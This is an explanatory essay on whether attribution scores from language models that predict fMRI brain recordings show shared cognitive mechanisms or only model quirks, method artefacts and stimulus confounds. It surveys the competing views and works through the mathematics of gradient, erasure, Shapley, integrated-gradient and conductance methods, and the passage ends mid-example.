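# Do attribution-based explanations of language models reveal cognitive mechanisms or artefacts of the model?

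## Attribution scores, brain recordings and the question that joins them

Attribution methods score how much each word of a text contributed to a language model's output. Computer scientists devised them to explain what neural networks do. Some researchers now also use the scores as evidence about how people process language, because the activity inside language models predicts human brain recordings and, in recent studies, the attribution scores do too.

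Take one sentence from a story: "Anna locked the door and put the key in her pocket." A language model receives the first ten words and predicts the eleventh, "pocket". An attribution method scores the ten earlier words, and might give "put" and "key" high scores and "the" a low one. A volunteer hears the same story in a brain scanner. Suppose the scores across the whole story predict activity in some part of the volunteer's brain. This might mean that the brain weighs the words of a sentence much as the model does, but the match could also come from the narrator's pace, a tendency of the model unrelated to meaning, or the arithmetic of the scoring method.

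### The model and its scores

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. After the last layer, it converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that brain researchers still often use, has 768 activations per token at every layer.

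Tokens affect one another through attention. At each layer, attention gives every earlier position a weight and mixes information from those positions into the current one in proportion to the weights.

Attribution scores reduce all of this to one number per word. The easiest method to picture is erasure, which deletes "key", runs the model again and measures how far the probability of "pocket" falls. Gradient methods calculate how sharply the output would change if the numbers that represent "key" changed very slightly. Other methods compare the sentence with an "empty" reference input, such as a row of zeros. These methods measure different things, so their scores for the same sentence may not agree.

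Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, used such scores to predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They scored ten words at a time for the word that came next in the story, rather than the word to which the model gave the highest probability, so that the scores concerned the text the listeners heard. They then moved the ten-word window along by one word and scored again, so each word appeared once in every position and received ten scores.

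### Recording the listener

Most of the recordings come from fMRI, a scan that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and measures each one every second or two. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels.

Speech is much faster than that. "Pieman", one of the stories Rahimi and colleagues used, has 957 words over 282 scans, or about 3.4 words per scan. The blood response to a word also builds up over several seconds and takes several more to fade, so no single reading isolates the response to "key" from the responses to the words around it. Intracranial recording, which uses electrodes surgeons have placed on or in patients' brains, follows activity within milliseconds but covers fewer sites and fewer people.

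### From text to brain score

Researchers usually connect a language model to brain scans by fitting an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from features of the text or of a language model. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and found that 22 used encoding models. Fitting one takes several steps, and some of the choices made along the way affect what a good result means.

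Researchers give the same text to the person and the model, then extract features, a set of numbers for each word. The features can be activations, which for GPT-2 are 768 numbers per word, or attribution scores, of which Rahimi and colleagues had ten.

Because several words fall within one scan, researchers have to pool the words' features. Rahimi and colleagues summed them, while Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) averaged them in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the number of words in the interval, so summed features can carry the word rate. This would have mattered less in the main dataset of Proietti and colleagues, because participants read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at a fixed pace of one word every half second, or four per scan. The choice of pooling method can also skew comparisons between models, as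 Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* when they tried several methods on the same data.

Because the blood response is delayed, researchers set copies of the features from earlier scans beside the current ones and use the regression to estimate how much each delay matters. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives an example with a scan every two seconds, in which the prediction for second 30 uses the features from seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. The regression fits these weights separately for each voxel, so researchers don't have to assume that blood responds at the same speed all over the brain. Rahimi and colleagues used the current scan and the five before it, a span of 7.5 seconds. This turned their ten scores into 60 numbers per scan, and it turns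 GPT-2's 768 activations into 4,608.

The regression then fits weights that predict one voxel's activity from those numbers. With 4,608 weights and only 282 scans, an ordinary regression could fit the data perfectly, including the noise, and would predict new data badly. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They choose the penalty's strength using only the training data, often separately for each voxel.

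Rahimi and colleagues tested the regression on data not used to fit it. They cut each story into five continuous stretches, fitted the regression on four, predicted brain activity in the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every stretch. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, here averaged over the five tests. A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and a score near 0 means the features gave no useful linear prediction.

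Keeping the stretches continuous matters because brain readings taken a few seconds apart resemble one another partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If researchers shuffle the scans before dividing them, a regression can do well just by treating neighbouring moments alike. Hadidi and colleagues traced some influential results to this mistake.

Even a sound brain score can look tiny, because fMRI is noisy. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score the noise allows. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) analysed existing brain recordings of 102 people reading Dutch sentences. A middle layer of a language model predicted their fMRI readings with an average correlation of 0.048. Predicting each person's readings from those of the other participants gave a noise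 ceiling of 0.060, so the model reached 80 per cent of the ceiling.

The ceiling is only an estimate. Caucheteux and King also analysed magnetic recordings of the same people's brain activity, where the model scored 0.041 against a supposed maximum of 0.020. Other groups estimate the ceiling differently, for instance by playing one stimulus to the same person several times and measuring how much of the response recurs. Rahimi and colleagues compared each listener with a group average that included that listener, which raises the ceiling and so lowers the percentages. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) leaves out every voxel whose ceiling is 0.4 or lower. Percentages and averages from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

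Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude only that when an encoding model successfully predicts activity in part of the brain, some of the information in the features is also present in that activity. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the brain produced the information in the same way.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and brain score

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between the faithfulness and plausibility of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In the sentence about Anna, a high score for "key" is plausible because keys go into pockets. But if the model relied mostly on "in her" because "in her pocket" is a common phrase, the score is unfaithful.

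Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which describes how the model actually worked. They imagine a judge making this mistake when reading a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that human opinion cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the model only when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have no bearing on how the model worked.

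No explanation captures everything a model does, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, describes measuring that degree as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They have to use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

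A brain score measures how well a set of numbers predicts a recording of brain activity. The recording is a fact about a person, so it cannot by itself establish how a model works. Rahimi and colleagues accept this, and offer the match with the brain as a probe of biological plausibility and not as "a standalone metric of explanation quality". A count of words can predict activity in a listener's brain even though it explains nothing about any model, while a perfectly faithful account of a model that worked quite unlike a brain might not predict that activity at all.

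### Where a match could come from

When attribution scores do predict a recording, the match has four possible sources, and more than one can be at work at a time.

The most interesting is shared computation, a step in processing language that the model and the brain both carry out. For example, both might link "her" back to "Anna" to work out whose pocket it is.

A model quirk is a real feature of the model's computation that comes from its architecture or training and has no counterpart in human language processing. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found a likely case in four models. The importance that each layer gave to each position in a ten-word window hardly changed when they scrambled the words (the correlation was above 0.99). People can also favour recent words, but the models' preference persisted even when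 the text no longer made sense.

Method artefacts come from the scoring, not the model. Ferrando and colleagues mention one example, saturation, which is a known weakness of simple gradient methods. If the model is almost certain of "pocket", a very small change to "key" barely moves the output, so "key" gets a score near zero even if deleting it would spoil the prediction.

A stimulus confound is a simple property of the text or speech that affects both the model's features and the brain's response, for different reasons. For example, when the narrator speeds up, each scan covers more words, so the summed features grow and the listener's auditory cortex has more speech to respond to. This problem is familiar enough that the code published with *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* includes word rate as a ready-made feature, so that researchers can remove its effect.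 *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) adds word frequency and the tendency of neighbouring moments to resemble each other to the list of possible confounds.

A quirk can also match brain activity by accident, as in the story-listening study by Rahimi and colleagues. They scored each word's contribution through individual layers as well as through the whole model. In the last layer, nearly all of the score went to the most recent word in the window, whatever that word was. Each word was the most recent once as the window moved, so each received one score near 1 and nine near 0. The sum of these scores over the words in a scan is therefore very nearly the number of words. The last layer's scores did predict activity across much of the cortex, but word count could explain this without any similarity in how the model and the listener handle meaning. Rahimi and colleagues inferred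 this from the form of the scores and did not rerun their word-rate control for each layer.

Anyone who uses attribution scores to draw conclusions about human language processing therefore needs the scores to describe what the model computes, and the model's computation to resemble the brain's. The first condition fails if the scores are an artefact, and the second fails if they accurately describe a quirk of the model that the brain doesn't share. A stimulus confound can make the scores match the brain recording even when both conditions fail, because the scores and the recording both follow the speech.

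Researchers can test the link between attribution scores and the model without brain data, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. The link between the model and the brain is harder to test. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, point out that a high brain score shows that a model contains information about brain activity but not why it does. The model and the brain may carry out the same operations, or only hold overlapping information about the words. Jia suggests using "correspondence" for any reproducible statistical association and "alignment" only for one that also survives strict controls and depends on a specific mechanism. If attribution scores predict brain activity well, that is a correspondence by these definitions, and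 calling it alignment would require further tests.

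## Three answers and where they part

Suppose an attribution method gives "key" a high score in the sentence about Anna, and the scores for the whole story predict activity in part of a listener's brain. Researchers interpret this result in three ways. On the shared-computation view, the score is a clue that the listener also used "key" to anticipate "pocket". On the artefact view, the scoring method or the speech itself may well have produced the match, and the score is no guide to how the listener processed the sentence. On the instrument view, the score is a reason to run an experiment, such as replacing "key" with another word and checking whether the listener's response changes. Few authors hold any of these views without qualification.

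### Shared computation

The shared-computation view starts from the fact that people and language models both interpret each word using the words before it. If only a few methods do this well, two systems that succeed are likely to use similar ones, even though one evolved and engineers built the other.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, develop this argument for vision. They picture a landscape in which each point is one possible setting of a network's parameters, and the point's height is how well the network performs its task with that setting. If the landscape has a single peak, every system that does the task well must be near it and share its features. If there are many peaks far apart, the one that evolution reached is an accident of history, and a network on another peak reveals little about the brain.

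Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle holds that the harder the task, the smaller the set of solutions. They define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Many networks can tell two plain shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Monkeys and people also recognise objects in cluttered scenes, so a network that can sort the photographs is more likely to resemble their visual systems. Cao and Yamins compare this to the fins that evolved separately in several lineages of animals, which differ in detail but are alike in the respects that matter for swimming.

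Cao and Yamins add a "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science: a theory that gets difficult predictions right probably captures something real, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Researchers had trained image networks on labelled photographs, without neural data, yet the middle layers predicted activity in intermediate visual areas of the brain and the later layers predicted activity in higher areas. Untrained networks, mismatched layers and even idealised models with perfect information about what each picture showed made worse predictions. Cao and Yamins compare the result to the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's model would produce the pattern that researchers had seen in X-ray photographs, and a very different structure probably wouldn't.

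Cao and Yamins made their case informally. Five years later, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a version of it for artificial networks in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish two ways a layer of one network can match a layer of another. In a weak match, one linear formula converts the activations of one layer into those of the other. Researchers use encoding models to look for this kind of match between a language model and the brain. In a strong match, individual units pair off across the two networks, and the units in each pair behave alike apart from a change of scale.

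A weak match sounds much easier to achieve, because a linear formula can mix the units freely. But each unit also applies a nonlinear step. A common version leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which puts a kink in the unit's response, and no linear formula of this kind can remove a kink. If two networks match weakly both before and after the nonlinear step, their kinks must fall in the same places, and the units that produce the kinks must pair off. The theorem gives a minimum:

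share of units that pair off ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which a network of that design can solve the task. A harder task has a larger m. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them to be nonlinear, at least 80 per cent of the units have partners in the other network. A further theorem shows that if two networks with no superfluous units match weakly at the last layer on a sufficiently hard task, they must also match at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

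The proofs concern pairs of artificial networks with similar layered designs, in which linear steps alternate with simple nonlinear ones. A transformer, the design behind GPT-2, also has attention, whose weights depend on the input words. Applying the result to a transformer and a brain therefore requires further assumptions. Even with those assumptions, fMRI could not confirm a strong match, because each voxel pools the activity of a great many neurons.

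*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) uses brain recordings from nine people listening to a podcast as evidence that the brain and GPT-2 both do three things when processing language. They predict the next word before it arrives, then compare the prediction with the actual word, so "shoe" would be a surprise after "put the key in her". They also represent the same word differently in different contexts, so the key in Anna's pocket differs from the key of a song.

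Goldstein and colleagues think the brain probably has its own way of carrying out the prediction. A transformer is built to process many words in parallel, while a listener takes them largely one by one. They call language models a "biologically feasible computational framework" in their abstract, but write in their discussion that transformers are "not biologically feasible". These statements are consistent only if "framework" means the three principles and not the machinery that implements them. Attribution scores describe what one particular transformer did with its input, and the brain could follow all three principles yet give "key" a quite different weight.

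Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, explain that interpreting a network in neuroscience means matching its parts to something in the brain, such as a region or a process like feedback from higher areas to lower ones. In AI research, it means working out how those parts contribute to the network's output. This distinction leaves room for attribution in both fields, but without a match to the brain, some features of a network will remain uninterpretable to neuroscientists. An engineer might be satisfied to learn that "key" contributed 40 per cent of the score for "pocket", but a neuroscientist would also want to know which brain process corresponds to the step that gave "key" its influence.

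If contravariance holds for language, researchers can expect to find such correspondences. But the principle is only about the link between the model and the brain, so it gives no reason to trust the attribution scores.

### Artefact

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found voxels that appeared to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan has 100,000 voxels and none of them responds to the photographs, testing each one with a false-alarm rate of one in twenty will still flag about 5,000.

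The paper uses "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that researchers know has no relevant mechanism. Attribution methods are among its examples, because they can produce sensible-looking results even for networks with random weights. A plausible-looking high score for "key" is poor evidence about the model if the same method could also give "key" a high score in a network that had learned nothing.

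A standard statistical correction removes the false signal in the dead salmon's brain scan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explaining neural networks is a harder problem, because the available observations often fit several incompatible explanations equally well. For example, two networks could give "pocket" the same probability after every possible sentence but compute it by different steps. An erasure method would give both networks identical scores. Those scores could be correct for both without revealing that their mechanisms differ.

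The paper recommends comparing every finding with what the same method returns for a network with random weights, but calls this a low bar. It also recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against rival accounts of the computation. The paper takes a pragmatic position and does not reject attribution altogether. It counts an explanation as good if it helps people predict and control the system, and it doesn't require a single true account of how the network works.

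Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the step from the model to the brain. They use formal logic to set out a pattern of reasoning they find in the neuroscience literature: if a model correlates with human brain data, then it does what humans do; this model correlates with the data; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin don't think anyone really believes the first premise about something as complex as the brain. A defensible premise would be the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with their data. Concluding from a correlation that the model does what humans do would then be affirming the consequent, the same mistake as concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

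Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply the faulty premise only when it helps. If correlation guaranteed that a model did what humans do, a model that behaved unlike humans could not correlate with their data. Image networks do behave unlike humans. For example, a change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can lead a network to label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually respond by adjusting the network or its training, while still claiming that it correlates with human data.

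The logical point rests on multiple realisability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and keep the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Opening the clockwork one won't show anyone how the digital one works, and it would be absurd to argue that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks do and both tell the time. Guest and Martin think the inference from networks to brains has the same form: both correlate with fMRI data, brains contain the mechanisms of cognition, and so networks must contain them too.

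Guest and Martin do allow some arguments from analogy. We can infer the melting point of a chemical element from one sample, because an element has a uniform composition. The same inference isn't safe for wax, because waxes are mixtures of different substances, so its safety depends on background facts and not on its form. Guest and Martin also accept that networks can be useful models, and that researchers can reasonably infer the best available explanation of a match. But this requires some good explanations to choose between, and they suspect that neuroscience doesn't yet have them.

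### How many solutions a task allows

The fin example supports inferring shared structure from shared function, while the clock example counts against it, because the two tasks differ in how tightly they restrict the possible solutions. Only some shapes work well for steering through water, but almost any regular process can drive a clock. If a clock also had to run for decades without winding, batteries or mains power, most designs would fail, and the rest would have more in common.

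Cao and Yamins can therefore accept that a correlation never proves a shared mechanism. Their argument is about probability, and it needs the additional premise that a model that worked differently would be unlikely to match the brain. Bayes' rule makes the importance of this premise clear:

odds of a shared mechanism after a match = odds before × (chance of a match if the mechanism is shared ÷ chance of a match if it isn't)

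Suppose a researcher initially gives a shared mechanism one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, and is sure that it would produce a match. If models with other mechanisms would match half the time, a match raises the odds only to 1 to 2, or one chance in three. If they would match one time in a hundred, a match raises the odds to 25 to 1. Guest and Martin's point about logic doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth, but they insist that a probabilistic argument, like a deductive one, has to rest on facts about how the model and the brain are related.

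Cao and Yamins can show that predicting activity in the visual system is difficult by pointing to rival models that did it less well. Researchers who study language have to show separately that their own predictions are difficult. Every stimulus confound, such as word rate, weakens their evidence because it makes it more likely that a model with quite different workings would also match the brain activity.

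Contravariance doesn't fill this gap on its own. Cao and Yamins call it a tautology, since adding requirements can never increase the number of systems that meet them. A harder task therefore has no more solutions than an easier one, but it may still have many. They present the principle as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They also accept that it can fail when a brain structure owes its form to an accident of evolution or development rather than to the demands of the task.

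The argument also depends on the brain and the model having similar tasks and resources. Cao and Yamins expect their solutions to differ to the extent that their tasks and resources do. GPT-2 learned only from predicting the next token, while Goldstein and colleagues think the brain probably learns from other simple objectives too. GPT-2 can also use the exact wording of the last 1,024 tokens, which no listener can hold in mind. A method that relies on that exact wording might solve the model's task but be useless to a person.

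The theorems also assume that neither network has superfluous parts, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes real networks as large systems with several separate pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when researchers disable one, another may take over. Such a network has superfluous parts, so the theorems don't guarantee that it will match another network unit by unit. Cao and Yamins advise researchers to use networks only just large enough for the task, because spare capacity allows more solutions.

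### Instrument

In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes using language models without first deciding how closely they resemble the brain. A traditional computational model is a hypothesis. Researchers build in the mechanism they think matters and check whether the model reproduces the data. GPT-2's mechanisms instead emerged during training, so researchers have to discover them, much as biologists have to discover how a fruit fly works.

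Toneva therefore wants researchers to use language models as model organisms, as biologists use flies and mice. They would locate a mechanism inside the model, disable it and see what changes. Toneva's group disabled a language model's knowledge of word length, and the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Attribution scores could help researchers decide what to disable, but the evidence would come from the effects of disabling it.

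When a model fits the brain too poorly to be useful, Toneva suggests training it further on brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching films. Researchers could then analyse the altered model to find new hypotheses about the brain. These "brain-tuned" models can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, so they have learned more than the peculiarities of their training recordings. But tuning removes the main support for the no-miracles argument, which was that the networks had never been trained on neural data. A match with the brain is much less surprising when researchers have trained the model to produce one.

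The comparison with animals is also imperfect. Mice and people have common ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect some findings in mice to hold for people. Toneva acknowledges that language models reflect neither the anatomy of the brain nor the evolutionary pressures that shaped it. Researchers therefore have to establish case by case which findings in models hold for people.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, worry more that researchers will mistake prediction for explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy accurately predicted the planets' movements with a system of circles upon circles, although the planets don't move that way. Serre and Pavlick also describe networks trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The networks predicted orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, which suggests that they hadn't learned the laws.

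Cao and Yamins could reply that predicting orbits was too easy, and that including the related problems in the task would have ruled out more of the wrong solutions. But they could say this whenever a model succeeds in the wrong way. To make contravariance testable, researchers would have to say in advance how hard a task must be before they expect convergence. Yamins and Nayebi's m is a step towards this, because it measures difficulty by the number of nonlinear units a task requires, though only for a given network design.

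Serre and Pavlick's most telling example is Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. After training, its internal activity corresponded more closely to human fMRI recordings. Yet in some cases Centaur predicted choices accurately without any information about the task, using only patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. A model can evidently come to match the brain more closely while relying partly on a method that people don't use to make decisions.

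Serre and Pavlick warn that if researchers don't understand why a model predicts the brain, they will only have replaced one black box with another. The two want to use the model's inner workings as a source of hypotheses about the brain. For example, researchers can add a list of numbers to a language model's activations for "good" and make it produce "bad". A different list makes it produce the Spanish "bueno". The same lists work in other contexts, which suggests that the model stores relations between meanings as consistent directions in its activations. If the brain does something similar, researchers should be able to recover such relations from brain activity with the same simple arithmetic, a prediction that an experiment could disprove.

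Serre and Pavlick think this kind of work is valuable even if the model's mechanisms differ from the brain's. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, Pavlick describes a theory of an AI system as a "candidate theory" of what happens in people. Pavlick thinks AI systems and people are extremely unlikely to work in exactly the same way, but also fairly unlikely to have nothing in common.

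This position is hard to dispute because it requires so little of the model. Hypotheses can come from anywhere, even a faulty attribution score, and researchers can still test them on people. But studying language models for this purpose is worthwhile only if it leads to better hypotheses than linguistics or psychology would have produced anyway. Neither Toneva nor Serre and Pavlick make this comparison.

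### Four questions

Much of the disagreement is about four questions that require different evidence. One is whether attribution scores are faithful to the model. The shared-computation view depends on faithful scores, whereas on the instrument view an unfaithful score may lead to nothing worse than a wasted experiment.

Even if the scores are faithful, an account of the model may not carry over to people. Whether it does may depend on how detailed the account is. The brain and GPT-2 could both predict the next word, for example, without both relying on "key" to predict "pocket". Claims based on attribution scores are of this more detailed kind, and the general arguments about shared tasks offer less support for them.

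It is also unclear what a brain score shows. Cao and Yamins consider a high score strong evidence of shared computation if plausible rival models fail at the same prediction. Guest and Martin think a correct model should score highly, but that an incorrect one may too. To choose between these readings, we need to know how well models known to differ from the brain, and simple measures such as word rate, predict the same recordings.

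Disabling part of a model can show what the model's output depends on, or why the model predicts a brain recording, but it changes nothing in the listener. To learn whether the listener used "key" to anticipate "pocket", researchers have to change the sentence the listener hears or the activity of the listener's brain.

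## How attribution methods score words and what their mathematics leaves open

The contribution of "key" to the prediction of "pocket" could mean how sensitive the prediction is to a slight change in "key", how much less likely "pocket" becomes when "key" is removed, or how much of the credit belongs to "key" rather than the other words. Each attribution method turns one of these ideas into a formula.

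### The output and the input

Researchers first choose the number they want to explain, written here as F(x), where x is the input. A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Rahimi and colleagues used gradient methods to explain the logit of the story's next word, but erased words to explain its probability. The logit and probability of the same token can move in opposite directions. If a word in the input raises the logit of "pocket" by 1 and the logit of "bag" by 3, "pocket" can become less probable.

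Proietti and colleagues explained the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicted the next word, so a helpful word lowers the loss. When the next word had several tokens, they averaged the loss over all of them, whereas Rahimi and colleagues explained only the first token. Such choices can make scores differ even if the scoring method is the same.

Gradient methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model, because they need an input that can change by tiny amounts and words can't. In the formulas below, xᵢₖ is the kth number in the embedding of token i.

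### Sensitivity to small changes

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢₖ is the rate at which the output changes when one of those numbers changes and the others stay the same. A computer can find the gradients for every token in a single pass backwards through the network. The simplest score adds up their sizes and ignores their signs:

gradient norm of token i = Σₖ |∂F/∂xᵢₖ|

A high gradient norm means that small changes to the token's embedding can change the output a lot. Computing the norm requires no reference input, but the norm doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the output.

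Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the number itself:

gradient × input = xᵢₖ · ∂F/∂xᵢₖ

In a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, this product is exactly what number k adds to the output. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept this argument but point out a side effect in images. If a program stores black as 0, the scores can never highlight a black ball on a white background, because the product is zero at every pixel of the ball. The method in effect uses zero as its reference, even when zero doesn't mean that nothing is there.

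Multiplying the gradient by the input removes one source of arbitrariness, the scale of the embeddings. If an engineer doubles every number in a simple network's embeddings and halves the weights that first act on them, the network still gives the same output for every sentence. Gradient × input also stays the same, but the gradient norms halve.

Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients in an image network could swing sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. They proposed averaging the gradient over n copies of the input, each with different random noise:

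SmoothGrad = (1/n) · Σ (gradient at x + noise)

Noise of about 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 copies improved them little. But Smilkov and colleagues had no independent record of what the network relied on, so they judged the results partly by how coherent the highlighted regions looked, which is a test of plausibility. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in the original pictures might have been a faithful account of the network.

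SmoothGrad now refers to more than one formula. Proietti and colleagues, for example, used it to average integrated gradients (described below) over five noisy copies of the input.

### Removing words

Erasure compares the output with and without a word:

erasure score of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Deleting each word in turn needs no gradient, only one extra run of the model per word. However, deleting "key" leaves "Anna locked the door and put the in her", and the model may predict badly because the text is ungrammatical. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises the same problem for tests that alter pixels, where the output may fall because the network was never trained on such an input. Researchers can put a placeholder in the gap, but the score then depends on which placeholder they choose.

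Erasure removes one word while all the others stay. Shapley values, which come from game theory, cover every combination. Researchers start with no words, add them one at a time, and record how much each word raises the output when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ F(S and i) − F(S) ]

Here p is the number of words, S is any set of words without word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and F(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies these values to machine-learning models.

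A window of ten words has 1,024 subsets, so computing exact Shapley values for every window in "Pieman" would take nearly a million runs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes ways to estimate the values with less computation, including sampling some of the subsets and fitting a weighted linear regression. Researchers must also decide what replaces the absent words, and this choice matters more when words tend to occur together.

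### Adding up gradients from a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to overcome saturation, which can give an important word a gradient near zero. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input, x′, to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢₖ = (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢₖ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the embeddings in the sentence move together in a straight line from their reference values to their real values. At α = 0.5, every embedding is halfway. The score for each number in an embedding is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by its change from reference value to real value.

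Computers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5 per cent, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its output was highly nonlinear. Proietti and colleagues used 20 steps, and five in their version of SmoothGrad.

The reference is harder to choose for text than for images, where a black picture is a natural starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding. No word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give an empty string as a possible reference for a sentiment classifier.

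### Conductance

Conductance extends integrated gradients to the model's internal units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a unit y as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it:

conductance of y = Σᵢₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢₖ) dα

The product inside the integral combines how strongly the input affects the unit with how strongly the unit affects the output. Like integrated gradients, the method needs a reference and repeated gradient calculations. Rahimi and colleagues created their reference by replacing every token with token 0 in the model's vocabulary. In GPT-2 this is an exclamation mark, so the "empty" text was a row of exclamation marks.

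Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in output between the reference and the input, assuming that every route from input to output passes through those units. Rahimi and colleagues measured conductance in one component of each transformer layer, the MLP sublayer. The model adds this sublayer's output to the values it already has, so some of the input's influence bypasses the sublayer, and the sublayer's conductances need not add up to the whole change.

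Conductance can also be misleading as a score for words. By the time a transformer has processed "her" through several layers, attention has mixed information about "Anna" into the activations at that position. If researchers add up the conductance of the units there, the total includes the influence of "Anna" as well as "her".

### From 768 numbers to one word

All the gradient methods except the gradient norm give a separate score for each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 token's embedding. Researchers can add these scores, so that positive and negative ones partly cancel, or take a norm, which measures their overall size. The L1 norm is the sum of the scores' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Rahimi and colleagues used the L2 norm for gradient × input and the L1 norm for their other methods.

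Whether a method sums a token's scores or takes their norm can change what the combined score means. Suppose one token has two scores, +3 and −2, and another has −3 and −2. Their sums are +1 and −5, so the first token slightly raises the output and the second strongly lowers it. But both tokens have the same L1 norm (5) and the same L2 norm (about 3.6).

Rahimi and colleagues and Proietti and colleagues both scored words with several tokens by adding the token scores together. If those scores are norms, they can never cancel, so a word with three tokens may score highly just because it has more tokens. Models tend to split rare and long words into more tokens, and word frequency can also affect brain activity, so adding the scores could introduce a stimulus confound.

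### Two words that can each do the job

In "The doctor and the nurse worked at the", either "doctor" or "nurse" might be enough for a model to predict "hospital". A simple model of this situation is

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

where a is 1 if "doctor" is present and 0 if it is absent, and b does the same for "nurse". The output rises with a + b but never exceeds 1. The input is (1, 1), the reference is (0, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

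At the input, a + b is 2, well above the point where the output stops rising. A small change to either word doesn't affect the output, so the gradient, its norm and gradient × input are all 0 for both words.

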